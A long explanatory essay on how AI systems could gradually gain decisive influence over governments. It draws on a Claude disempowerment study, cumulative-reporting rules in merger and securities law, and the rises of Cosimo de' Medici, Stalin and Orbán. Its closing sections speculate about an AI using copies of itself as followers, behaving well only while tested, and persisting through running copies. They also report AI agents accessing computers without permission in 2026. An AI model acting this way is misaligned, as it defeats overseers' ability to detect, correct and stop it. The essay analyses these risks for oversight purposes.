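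Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't prove that users failed to notice anything, since some people may like being told what to do. But if users had noticed the disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

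The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that something had actually gone wrong. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of them had sent a message that Claude wrote, regretted it and come back to complain, with comments like "it wasn't me". The difference in ratings seems to arise because a badly judged message gets an angry reply from a partner, whereas a belief in a conspiracy may go on feeling true for years. Similarly, a bidder will complain about an AI's mistakes in procurement, but no such event shows an official that he has misjudged the AI's growing influence.

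Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They can't say why. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could also have produced part of the rise. If Claude fails less often at simple tasks, fewer people send a thumbs down about those tasks, and conversations about relationships become a larger share of the rated ones.

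The researchers had to use rated conversations for this because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. That limit is good for privacy, but it also removes the natural baseline for measuring a slow change.

The measurements are also rather rough. Claude itself classified the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since calling a moderate case mild would count as a success. A filter that ran before the classification discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. And because the researchers studied each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether any particular person was relying on Claude more and more, which is the kind of gradual change that matters most here.

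The study measures how much influence Claude might have over its users. It contains no evidence that Claude was trying to gain influence. In most cases, the users asked for the verdict or the script, often repeatedly.

### What shows up only in the total

Someone reading a single press release or scientific abstract often can't tell whether AI helped write it. Being wary of AI doesn't seem to help much, since *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no systematic link between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to identify its writing. But someone with a million abstracts can estimate how many of them were written with AI's help without knowing which ones.

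The method relies on AI using certain words more often than people do. Suppose that 5% of abstracts contained at least one of these words before chatbots became popular, and that 15% do now. If nothing else has changed, AI must have helped with at least 10% of today's abstracts. The real share could be much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts will contain none of the words. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in a 2025 paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

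Weixin Liang and colleagues applied a related method to other kinds of text in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, also from 2025. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. Chatbots were much weaker during the period both papers describe, so the shares are probably higher now.

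These estimates may be too high, because scientists who read a lot of AI-assisted papers may pick up the words that chatbots overuse and start using them in their own writing. They may also be too low, because authors who know which words suggest AI use can delete them. The estimates measure how much text AI has helped write or edit, not how much it has changed anyone's mind. A Danish biologist who asks a chatbot to correct her English, for example, has given it very little influence over biology.

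Even so, the method detects changes that individual readers miss, much as weather stations detect changes that memory misses, because it has a record from before the change began and counts roughly the same thing now as it did then. The abstracts and press releases are also public, so anyone who doubts the estimates can repeat them.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's study against a fresh sample of Claude's conversations, or verify that its AI classifier classified the conversations correctly. The study's four authors, two of whom work outside the company, published the instructions they gave the classifier, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. But if Anthropic had chosen not to publish, people outside the company would have had no way to find out what the conversations contained.

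Outsiders can still run their own experiments, and these can be cheap. The 1,506 people who wrote about social media earned $1.50 each, or about $2,300 in total. A university or newspaper could afford to test a popular writing assistant for slant every few months and compare the results with its first test. These tests would show how the assistant affects volunteers, but not how much a government department had come to depend on it.

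In procurement, the list of winning bidders is often public, so a journalist with a few years of contracts could discover that one supplier was winning too often. She would need the department's own records to discover how often officials had changed the AI's ranking, or which bids they never saw. The ministry and the company that runs the AI could find out, if they had kept the drafts.

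## Rules that count many small steps together

A ministry has little reason to keep years of an AI's drafts unless a law requires it to. Lawmakers have faced similar problems with investors who buy control of a company a few shares at a time, and with firms that buy their rivals one by one. In each case, they had to choose what to count, over what period, and whose steps to add together.

### Shares and cash

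An investor who wants control of a listed company would rather buy quietly, because the share price goes up once people know. In the United States, anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a class of a company's shares has to file a public report. Investors who want control file a detailed form called Schedule 13D, and most others can use a shorter one. The rule applies to the whole stake, however many purchases went into it and however long they took, and nobody has to prove that the investor had a plan. Going over 5% is legal, but the managers and the other shareholders then know who is buying.

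They find out a little late. The SEC (2023), which regulates US securities markets, cut the deadline for the detailed form from 10 days to five business days, but someone who buys 0.5% of a company every business day could still hold about 7.5% by the time the form is due.

The rules treat investors who act together as a single investor. Once they form a group, a purchase by any member counts towards the group's total, as Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* explains. Without this rule, ten allies could each hold 4.9% and together own nearly half the company without telling anyone.

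US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they add together everything a customer pays in on the same day. A customer with $45,000 could avoid a report by paying in $9,000 on each of five days. U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

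A baker who deposits $9,000 every week because she earns that much has done nothing wrong, but her bank records may look the same as a criminal's. The IRS seized money from many businesses like hers before Congress, in 2019, largely limited such seizures to money from illegal sources. It is hard to tell how well the ban on splitting deposits to avoid reporting works. TRAC, which publishes figures on federal prosecutions, listed four convictions in an incomplete count for fiscal year 2026. That could mean that the ban deters people or that prosecutors seldom use it.

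A similar ban could apply to a company that split one large AI contract into ten to avoid a review. It would be hard to apply to an AI system, because prosecutors would have to show what the system was trying to do. It also would not apply when offices hand over work for convenience. A rule like the one for shares could cover all these cases, because it depends only on the total.

### When small mergers became exempt

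Before 1976, American companies could merge without telling the government. Some merged quietly, hoping the businesses would be too integrated to separate by the time anyone objected. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and that the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to report large mergers in advance and wait while the antitrust agencies examined them.

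In 2001 Congress raised the main reporting threshold from about $15 million to $50 million, but didn't change which mergers were illegal. The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to find out what companies do when they no longer have to report. He examined over 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. His *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives these yearly averages:

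| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers: reports to the agencies | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt mergers: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Larger mergers: reports to the agencies | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger mergers: investigations | 286 | 250 |

Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell by more than 90%, although the agencies could still have challenged any of them.

Wollmann also tested whether competitors had started buying each other more often. Mergers in general became less common after 2001, so he compared mergers between competitors with mergers between companies in different industries, separately for small and large deals. If something in the economy had made competitors keener to merge, the large deals should have shown it too, but they didn't. Among the newly exempt deals, there were about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than the comparison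 predicted. The estimate fell to around 240 when he left out deals above $150 million, and also when he left out software companies. Before 2001, some competitors had apparently held back because they expected the agencies to stop them.

The companies bought in these extra mergers were small, with average sales of about $16 million a year, but those bought over ten years had combined annual sales of about $53 billion.

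Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but points out that Wollmann couldn't show they did any harm. Two companies in the same broad industry category may not compete, and some owners may only have wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a review. This was a fair criticism of the 2019 paper, but Wollmann has since studied an industry in which harm is easier to measure.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they go somewhere nearby, and a local market may consist of just two clinics worth $3–5 million each. The government sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, made the buyer sell clinics in close to 90% of the reported purchases that would have left very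 little local competition, but it almost never stepped in when a purchase was exempt from reporting, even if the purchase created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, survival rates fell from 86% to 84% and hospitalisation rates rose from 64% to 68%.

In a clinic with 100 patients, a fall of 2 percentage points in the survival rate means two more deaths, which the staff could easily put down to bad luck. Someone had to combine the records of many clinics to see the pattern.

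This is the most direct evidence available of how people use small steps that they don't have to report, but it comes from companies that wanted to grow and had lawyers to tell them where the threshold was. It applies better to an AI company seeking government contracts, or an AI seeking influence, than to offices that delegate for convenience. Those offices have not been holding back for fear of a review, so a reporting rule might change their behaviour less.

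### A buyer's whole series of deals

Reporting each merger isn't enough if every merger in a series looks harmless by itself. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, the antitrust agencies may therefore examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. According to National Law Review, they can look at a company's past and current deals in a market, as well as its plans for more. The guidelines set no fixed period. This approach could suit a case like the FTC's September 2023 lawsuit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which it accused of buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas to raise prices. The company had begun buying practices in 2012, 11 years before the lawsuit.

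The guidelines remained in use after the US government changed in 2025. Ferguson, the FTC's new chairman, told staff to use them until the agencies adopted a revision, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, treats them as current. JD Supra points out that they do not bind the courts. They may also have changed little in high tech, the industry that worried people most. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, notes that they gave the agencies a way to challenge serial acquisitions, but he describes the outcome in his subtitle as "A Null Result".

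One weakness is that companies still don't have to report most small deals, so the agencies may not know that a series exists. In 2020 the FTC ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to list the unreported acquisitions they had made over the previous decade. The agency took 18 months to publish the results, which covered hundreds of deals. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that the number of mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% after 2001, relative to those with published prices. He takes this as a sign that companies were trying to avoid the agencies' attention.

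A government that wanted to review an AI's growing authority as a whole would have the same problem. It could give an auditor the power to look at all the extensions together, but the auditor could do little if the ministries had kept no record of the small ones.

### Harm from many unconnected projects

The rules on shares, cash and mergers add up the steps of one person, company or group. Environmental assessment can also add up steps taken by people acting independently. Under US regulations introduced in 1978, a federal agency considering a project had to estimate the project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future projects, whoever carried them out.

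Suppose salmon stop spawning in a river once it has lost 30% of its water, and farms already take 25%. A new farm that would take 2% looks harmless by itself. A cumulative assessment would show that the river has room for only two such farms. The assessor measures what is happening to the river, so it doesn't matter whether anyone planned the total. This makes environmental assessment the closest legal parallel to AI influence that grows because many offices find AI convenient. But the US rules required agencies only to study the effects, and they could still approve the farm afterward.

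Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above a certain area, and smaller operations went on destroying valuable bogs without one. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that a country can't rely on size alone if this lets projects with a large combined effect escape assessment.

The United States has since loosened its rules. In 2025 the White House office responsible for the national regulations withdrew them, and the Supreme Court ruled that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that might follow from the one it is considering. Developers and many politicians had complained for years that assessments were too long and too slow.

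### What exists for AI in late 2026

No law seems to limit, or even measure, the combined influence of AI over a government's decisions. Several laws and policies cover parts of the problem:

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it covers | Does it add up deployments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories of AI uses | In law | Each use, listed by its agency | No |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Government policy, not statute | Each tool | No |
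| EU register of high-risk AI | In law, but the duties on high-risk systems have not started | Each system, and its use by public authorities | No |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Government policy | Each federal system, with a human making the final decision where the stakes are high | No |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Computing power used in training, and number of users | Partly |
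| EU rules on financial firms' IT suppliers | In force | Each firm's contracts with suppliers | Yes, for dependence on a supplier |
| Minimum human participation, proposed by RAND researchers | Proposal | Humans in decision-making groups | It would track changes over time |

The registers provide some of the information needed for a running total, but nobody has to calculate one. Suppose a ministry registers ten AI tools and describes each accurately. If the entries don't show how often officials approve each tool's work unchanged, a reader can't tell whether the ten tools together have left the officials anything to decide. The ministry can add ten more the following year without anyone having to assess the combined effect of all twenty.

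Limits on delegated authority have the same gap. Canada already requires a human to make the final decision in the most serious cases. Once the relevant part of the EU's AI Act applies, two people will generally have to confirm a remote facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. Both rules set a minimum of human participation for each decision separately. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments also track the human share of decisive coalitions across different fields over time. No government appears to require such tracking by law.

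The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, let the European Commission consider a model's number of users across deployments when deciding whether its developer must meet stricter safety duties. But a model may gain less influence from a million people who use it to correct their spelling than from one ministry that uses it to choose suppliers.

European financial law comes closest to keeping a running total of small steps. Since January 2025, banks and insurers have had to keep registers of their contracts with IT suppliers. Supervisors combine these registers to find the suppliers the financial system depends on most, which they can then oversee directly. If half of Europe's banks bought the same company's AI service for deciding on loans, supervisors could see that in the registers, but not how often a loan officer disagreed with the AI. A government could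 combine its own ministries' registers in the same way.

A rule that counts an AI's small steps together would also need some version of the rule that treats investors acting together as one. Suppose ten suppliers each sell a ministry a product that settles 4% of its contracts, and all ten products run on the same AI model. If the ministry reviews only products that settle more than 10%, it will review none of them, although the model settles 40% of the contracts. The suppliers have not agreed on anything, so a test of whether they were acting together would miss this. The ministry would have to add up the shares by model as well as by supplier.

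### Choosing what to count, and who pays for it

Influence has no agreed unit, whereas a shareholding is a percentage of a fixed total and cash is counted in dollars. A ministry could count the contracts on which officials followed the AI's ranking, the tasks officials no longer do themselves, or the money the AI helps to spend. These measures could give different answers.

Merger law uses the size of a deal as a rough measure of the harm it might do to competition. This can be useful, but it works badly for a dialysis clinic, which is cheap to buy and may be the buyer's only rival in town. A government that used price to decide which AI systems to review would probably miss a cheap tool that selects the figures a commission sees. It would do better to use several measures and let an auditor examine a small system that seemed unusually important.

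People also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. In a study of US mergers from 2001 to 2019, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found an unusual number of deals just below the size at which companies had to report them. The cluster moved with the threshold as it rose each year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). They found no such cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which companies never had to report. The academic paper of the same title puts the excess at 28% to 45% more deals than expected. Some buyers apparently kept the price low by offering the seller other benefits, such as a job for its chief executive, even though the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid reporting it.

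This objection is strongest against rules that apply a threshold to each step. A company that keeps each purchase below the merger threshold can keep buying rivals. If a ministry must instead hold a review when AI settles 30% of its contracts, it may well stop at 29%, but people would still settle the other 71%. The government would have to keep the definition constant. It would also have to count all the offices together, because otherwise the ministry could get round the limit by moving work between them.

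Finally, most of the people who fill in the forms have done nothing harmful. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that companies notified the US agencies of 1,637 mergers in 2020 and that the agencies investigated 169, or about one in ten. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. He leaves out the cost to companies, which he thinks a simpler form for small deals would keep low.

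An AI rule could work in a similar way. Every ministry would report a few numbers, and only ministries whose numbers exceeded a threshold would face a full review. AI companies already measure how much customers use their systems for billing, so some of the numbers would take little work to collect. Measuring how often officials disagree with the AI would take more work, since someone would have to record what they did with each recommendation.

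Such a rule might still have trouble in court. In 2024 the FTC expanded its merger form and expected the new version to take about three times as long to complete. A federal judge in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026, partly because the FTC could not name one illegal merger that the extra questions would have prevented, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement*. The old form returned in March, after an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, as Mondaq's *Merger Notification Update* reports. A regulator who proposed to count AI's influence would find it even harder to name a past case that the rule would have prevented, because no AI has yet gained decisive power.

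## When gradual power was noticed in history, and whether it was stopped

Many people have gained control of a state slowly, including Cosimo de' Medici in Florence, Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Other people noticed what they were doing. Lenin warned against Stalin less than nine months after Stalin became General Secretary of the Communist Party, and European lawyers criticised Orbán's new constitution about two months after parliament passed it. But Cosimo's rivals exiled him for only a year, Stalin's colleagues never removed him, and Orbán's opponents needed 16 years to vote him out.

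### A banker who answered requests

Early 15th-century Florence was a republic whose chief magistrates served two-month terms. Cosimo, who ran the Medici bank, dominated the city from 1434 until he died in 1464, but he held its highest office for only three terms. He rarely spoke in public. He might answer a passionate appeal with only "Yes my son, I shall look into that", and the outcome tended to serve his interests.

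Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, call this style robust action. A robust action makes sense from several points of view at once, so nobody can infer a single purpose from it. The person who takes it keeps his options open while other people commit themselves. In 1427, for example, when war was draining the city's finances, Cosimo lent the state a large part of his bank's money. The loan was patriotic, but it was also a good investment, because the state paid above-average interest, and it earned him a year on a public finance board. A rival who called the loan a bid for power would have had to explain why it wasn't just patriotism or a good investment.

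The style worked because of where the Medici stood among the leading families. Padgett and Ansell first looked for an obvious difference between the Medici's supporters and their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, but median family wealth was nearly the same, at 20,874 florins on the Medici side and 21,053 on the other. They then mapped marriages, partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 families. The oligarchs had married one another so often that many families had a plausible claim to lead. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another and reached the rest of the elite mostly through the Medici.

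A centralisation score is 0 if every family is equally important as a go-between and 1 if all connections run through a single family. For marriages, it was 0.36 among Medici supporters and 0.18 among oligarchs. For economic ties, it was 0.43 and 0.20.

The Medici also kept their marriage ties separate from their business ties. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families nearby. Only 14% of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 59% of their economic ties. The old families despised the newer ones. The two halves of the party therefore seldom met and had little chance to compare what each believed the Medici wanted.

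Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo didn't design the Medici network. Florence's wool workers had briefly seized the government in 1378. The oligarchs who regained power in 1382 refused to marry into families that had collaborated with the revolt, so outcasts like the Medici had to marry other outcasts from across the city. In the 1420s, ruinous war taxes led the newer families to seek a protector, and they turned to the Medici because the other old families rejected them. The earliest evidence that the Medici coordinated their supporters to manipulate elections dates from 1427. Much of the network was already in place in 1420, but an investigator searching for a plot then would probably have found nothing, because there was none.

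The list of Medici supporters comes mainly from letters to and from the Medici, which may make the party look more centred on the family than it was. Padgett and Ansell also mapped the network already knowing that the Medici had taken power. Nobody in Florence had such a map, and Padgett and Ansell think even Cosimo saw only the part of the network around him.

Still, some people noticed the family's rise. In Machiavelli's history of Florence, written almost a century later, an elder statesman called Niccolò da Uzzano warns his colleagues about Cosimo's father, telling them that such troubles are easy to oppose at the start and hard to cure once they have grown. They ignore him because they envy his reputation and want allies against him. When a friend later urges him to act against Cosimo, Niccolò replies that they would have to accuse Cosimo of being kind, helpful, generous and popular,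 and that no law forbids any of these. Machiavelli composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how he understood the problem than of what anyone said.

In 1433 the oligarchs, led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi, finally sent Cosimo and his brother into exile. This was a sensible way to break up the Medici party, because its members were connected only through the family and couldn't easily coordinate without it. But the brothers secretly sent orders from Venice. Florence also still chose its magistrates by lot, and in the late summer of 1434 the draw produced a government friendly to the Medici. When Rinaldo summoned his allies that September to seize the city hall, only some of them came. Those who did consulted one another and began to drift away, while Medici supporters quickly gathered to defend the building. Cosimo was home by October, and his enemies were exiled.

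Medici rule survived serious challenges in 1465–66 and 1478 and fell in 1494, according to Reviews in History's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. Cosimo's power was therefore never decisive in the strict sense, although he was able to exile people in 1434.

### The secretary who filled the posts

In April 1922 the newspaper *Pravda* printed a short notice that Stalin had become General Secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee. It read like routine bureaucratic news, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*. The party wanted a good organiser to tidy up its administration. Earlier secretaries had sent the post, filed documents and issued circulars, and Stalin's early biographer Boris Souvarine wrote that they had never encroached on the Central Committee's authority.

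The secretariat also helped assign party jobs. Each appointment was a small administrative matter, but local party secretaries strongly influenced who went to the party congress, the congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the General Secretary. Every loyal official Stalin placed in a province made him slightly harder to remove. The reasons for these officials' loyalty are less obvious, and Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, calls the sources of Stalin's power "much described and little studied". Some officials may have been grateful for their jobs, and others may have wanted protection from local rivals.

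Lenin, who led the party, noticed quickly. In December 1922, seriously ill, he warned in a dictated letter that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not always use it cautiously enough. In January he added that Stalin was too rude and that the party should find a way to replace him with someone more patient and loyal.

Few others were in a position to notice. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* points out that Stalin gained great power before he was famous. Khrushchev later told a party congress that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. Souvarine thinks Lenin's remark would have been obscure to anyone outside the party's upper ranks. However, it was the people in those ranks who could have dismissed Stalin.

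The party's leaders didn't discuss Lenin's letter until May 1924, four months after his death. It criticised all the leading candidates to succeed him, so none of them was keen to publicise it. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev had allied with Stalin against Leon Trotsky, whom they thought more dangerous, and they assured the Central Committee that Lenin's fears had not come true. Trotsky kept quiet. The committee let Stalin stay in his post, and delegates to that month's congress heard the letter only in closed meetings. These rivals were watching each other closely, as Lindblom would have expected, but most of them were watching Trotsky, who was better known than Stalin.

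Kamenev changed his mind and told the congress of December 1925 that Stalin could not unite the party. By then Stalin had been helping to fill posts for more than three years, and the opposition lost by 559 votes to 65. In 1924, persuading the Central Committee might have been enough. The historian E. A. Rees relates a story that a disgruntled group at the 1934 congress sounded out opinion on removing Stalin as General Secretary, but the story comes from the émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky and the evidence for it is thin. There is better evidence that many of the delegates were later arrested. Khrushchev reported in 1956 that the police had arrested 1,108 of the 1,966.

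Lenin wanted the party to replace Stalin as general secretary, but that might not have been enough, because the next secretary would have had the same control over appointments.

### Hungary's laws

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution alone. It stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 and adopted an electoral system that favoured the largest party. Later it handed many universities to foundations run largely by its allies.

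Fidesz could defend most of these changes one at a time. Italy's constitutional court also has 15 judges, for example, and Greece has given the largest party extra seats. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued in *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that outsiders who assess a government with a checklist can approve every item and miss what the items do together. A larger court is harmless if several parties choose the new judges, but Fidesz had already changed the rules so it could choose them alone.

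The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised Hungary's new constitution in June 2011, before it took effect. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the new retirement age for judges. Hungary changed the law, but by then it had filled many of the senior posts, and many of the judges never got their old positions back. In 2013 the European Parliament objected to the changes as a whole, including how quickly they followed one another.

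As Hungary's government accumulated power, the EU could have suspended the country's voting rights only if every other member state agreed, and Poland's government promised to veto the suspension. From 2022 the EU instead withheld billions of euros in funding.

Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, after he had governed for 16 years. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won enough seats to amend the constitution without other parties, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Fidesz had tilted elections in its own favour, but a party that beat it could still take office, and the electoral system, which favours the largest party, now helped Tisza.

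It isn't clear how much the voters cared about the courts. Antena 3's *Peter Magyar schimbă constituția Ungariei* notes that Magyar inherited failing public services and a stagnant economy. If these problems turned people against Fidesz, voters stopped Orbán's accumulation of power partly because his government had performed badly. An AI that gained influence by providing good services would not give people that reason to stop it.

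Magyar's government is now using its two-thirds majority to undo what Fidesz did when it had one. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit will apply to Magyar and, retroactively, to Orbán (Bayer, 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*), who has already served 20 years. Some critics think parliament can't apply the limit to earlier prime ministers, according to Newsbeast's *Τέλος στην επιστροφή του Όρμπαν*.

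In July, members voted by 139 to 6 for an amendment that would end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had chosen. Lidovky.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta* reports that Fidesz boycotted the vote and that Orbán described the methods as autocratic. The amendment would also restore the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws and force four of its 15 judges to retire. Restoring this power is a fairly clear repair because it lets a body outside the government reject budget laws. Whether removing the judges is also a repair depends on who chooses their successors.

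When Magyar took over, Fidesz loyalists were still in the state, the media and the courts. His government has moved quickly to reshape the state, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Ministerpräsident Magyar kündigt neue Verfassung an* (2026) reports that he plans a new constitution that would let him replace more officials from the Orbán era. But Antena 3 points out that any later government with two thirds of the seats could abolish the term limit.

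### How often a decline is reversed

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to score how democratic countries are. Its researchers call a sustained and substantial fall in a country's score "autocratization". A fall counts as an episode only if the country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by at least 0.1 in total.

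Some countries recover after a decline in democracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a democratic turnaround, now usually called a U-turn, as a decline closely followed by a substantial recovery linked to it, for example because citizens mobilised against the decline. The recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline. The paper identifies 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of all episodes of decline. Over the last 30 years of that period the share was 70%. In 93% of turnarounds, democracy returned to roughly its old level or rose above it. Nord later reported 102 turnarounds among 198 episodes up to 2023, or 52%.

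These figures include declines in countries that were already autocracies. Among declines that began in democracies, 46% ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down, according to a V-Dem Institute brief covering 1900 to 2023. The figure for the last 30 years is 42%, perhaps because some recent declines haven't had time to reverse. The 46% excludes declines that people stopped before democracy broke down, so it understates how often people stopped or reversed a decline.

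Of the 44 turnarounds that Nord and colleagues found starting in democracies, 39 went through a period of autocracy before democracy recovered. This suggests that people are unlikely to correct a slow loss of power early on. But people have often recovered a democracy after losing it, so the breakdown of democracy doesn't by itself give anyone decisive power.

The declines that reversed did so about five years after they began, on average. That average leaves out declines that have not reversed, so it is a poor guide to how long any particular one will last; Hungary's lasted 16 years.

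V-Dem's definition also excludes the earliest successes, because a decline that people stop after the score has dropped by 0.05 never counts as an episode. In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the political scientist Carolina Plescia names early action as the most important of three factors, ahead of strong institutions and protest. She may well be right, but data on turnarounds can't test this properly because they leave out the countries that acted earliest.

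Recoveries often don't last. Among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to hold their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Nord and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with Zambia as an example of a turnaround, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cited Zambia to illustrate how fragile turnarounds can be.

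That report counts 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Ten of the 18 are reversing an earlier decline, including the three new ones, Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius (V-Dem Institute, 2026). The data end before Hungary's election.

### Whether the countries changed or the experts did

All these numbers depend on expert judgement, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that experts' standards have stayed constant. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Their simulations showed that average scores could fall simply because experts had become harsher. They couldn't rule out that leaders had switched to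 subtler methods that their indicators miss, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify believing it.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that supposedly objective indicators also involve judgement and leave out much of what people mean by democracy. They found little evidence that growing pessimism among the experts explained the decline.

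Election results and expert ratings could each be misleading about Hungary. Orbán's party won four elections and lost the fifth, which also happens in healthy democracies, so the results alone would not have revealed a problem. The experts also considered the courts and the media, and V-Dem had classified Hungary as an autocracy for years, but this did not mean that voters could no longer remove Orbán.

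The dispute matters less for the reversal rate than for the worldwide trend. If experts grew steadily harsher, they would record false declines that never reversed, which would make reversals look too rare. Random mistakes would make reversals look too common, because a score that is too low by accident usually goes back up.

A government that wanted to track AI's influence would face the same choice between counting and expert judgment. It could easily count how often people overrule an AI, but that count would leave out the bids the AI never shortlisted. Experts judging who really makes the decisions could consider those bids, but their standards might drift as they got used to AI.

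### What carries over to AI

Cosimo and Stalin are famous because they succeeded. Florence had other ambitious bankers and the Communist Party had other ambitious secretaries, but few people have heard of the ones whose colleagues stopped them early. The two cases therefore show that someone can keep gaining power after a warning, but not how often this happens. V-Dem's data are better for estimating frequency, although many of the declines they record began with a coup, which is sudden and hard to miss.

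Death also limited how long each of the three men could hold power. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years Khrushchev had denounced him to the party. People who want to reduce an AI's influence can't count on outliving it. A ministry may replace its AI model every year, but if the new model takes over the same files and tasks, it can inherit the old one's influence, much as a new General Secretary would have inherited Stalin's.

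Human leaders also need followers, who can change their minds, as Rinaldo's did outside the city hall. An AI could give some of the work of followers to copies of itself, which might be less likely to desert if they shared its goals. For now, it would still need people to run its computers and carry out most of its decisions. If many of those people came to distrust it at the same time, it would be in a weaker position than Cosimo was.

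Cosimo's style seems the closest to what AI assistants already do, which is mostly to respond to requests. Many offices use the same assistant for unrelated purposes, and each office sees only its own dealings with it. If two ministries stop talking directly because an AI passes information between them, the AI will hold the position that the Medici held between their supporters, even if it has no goals of its own.

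Nobody in Florence had a map of Cosimo's connections, but a government could draw one of an AI's. If somebody keeps records of the AI's messages, an auditor could calculate each year how much of the communication between ministries runs through it, much as Padgett and Ansell did with marriages and loans. Cosimo's rivals never worked out what he wanted, but the auditor could do this without knowing the AI's goals.

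Investigators can also test an AI in ways that nobody could test Cosimo. They can give copies of it a request a thousand times, vary one detail, such as which firm would benefit, and see whether the advice changes. They can study its inner workings as well, though researchers understand these only partly. But an AI that recognised the test might behave well until it was over, so a good result would be only limited evidence that it is trustworthy.

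Switching off an AI is much easier than deposing a ruler, if people can still manage without it. But they would have to find every running copy and deal with any person or system still acting on its instructions. The oligarchs of Florence exiled Cosimo de' Medici but left him able to send orders, and he was back in about a year.

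## Whether AI systems can be stopped once people depend on them

In 2026, several AI companies had to restrain their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, after the agents accessed computers without permission. Hardly anyone outside the companies depended on these agents, so stopping them barely affected the public. The incidents therefore show how quickly people notice and stop an AI when stopping it is easy.

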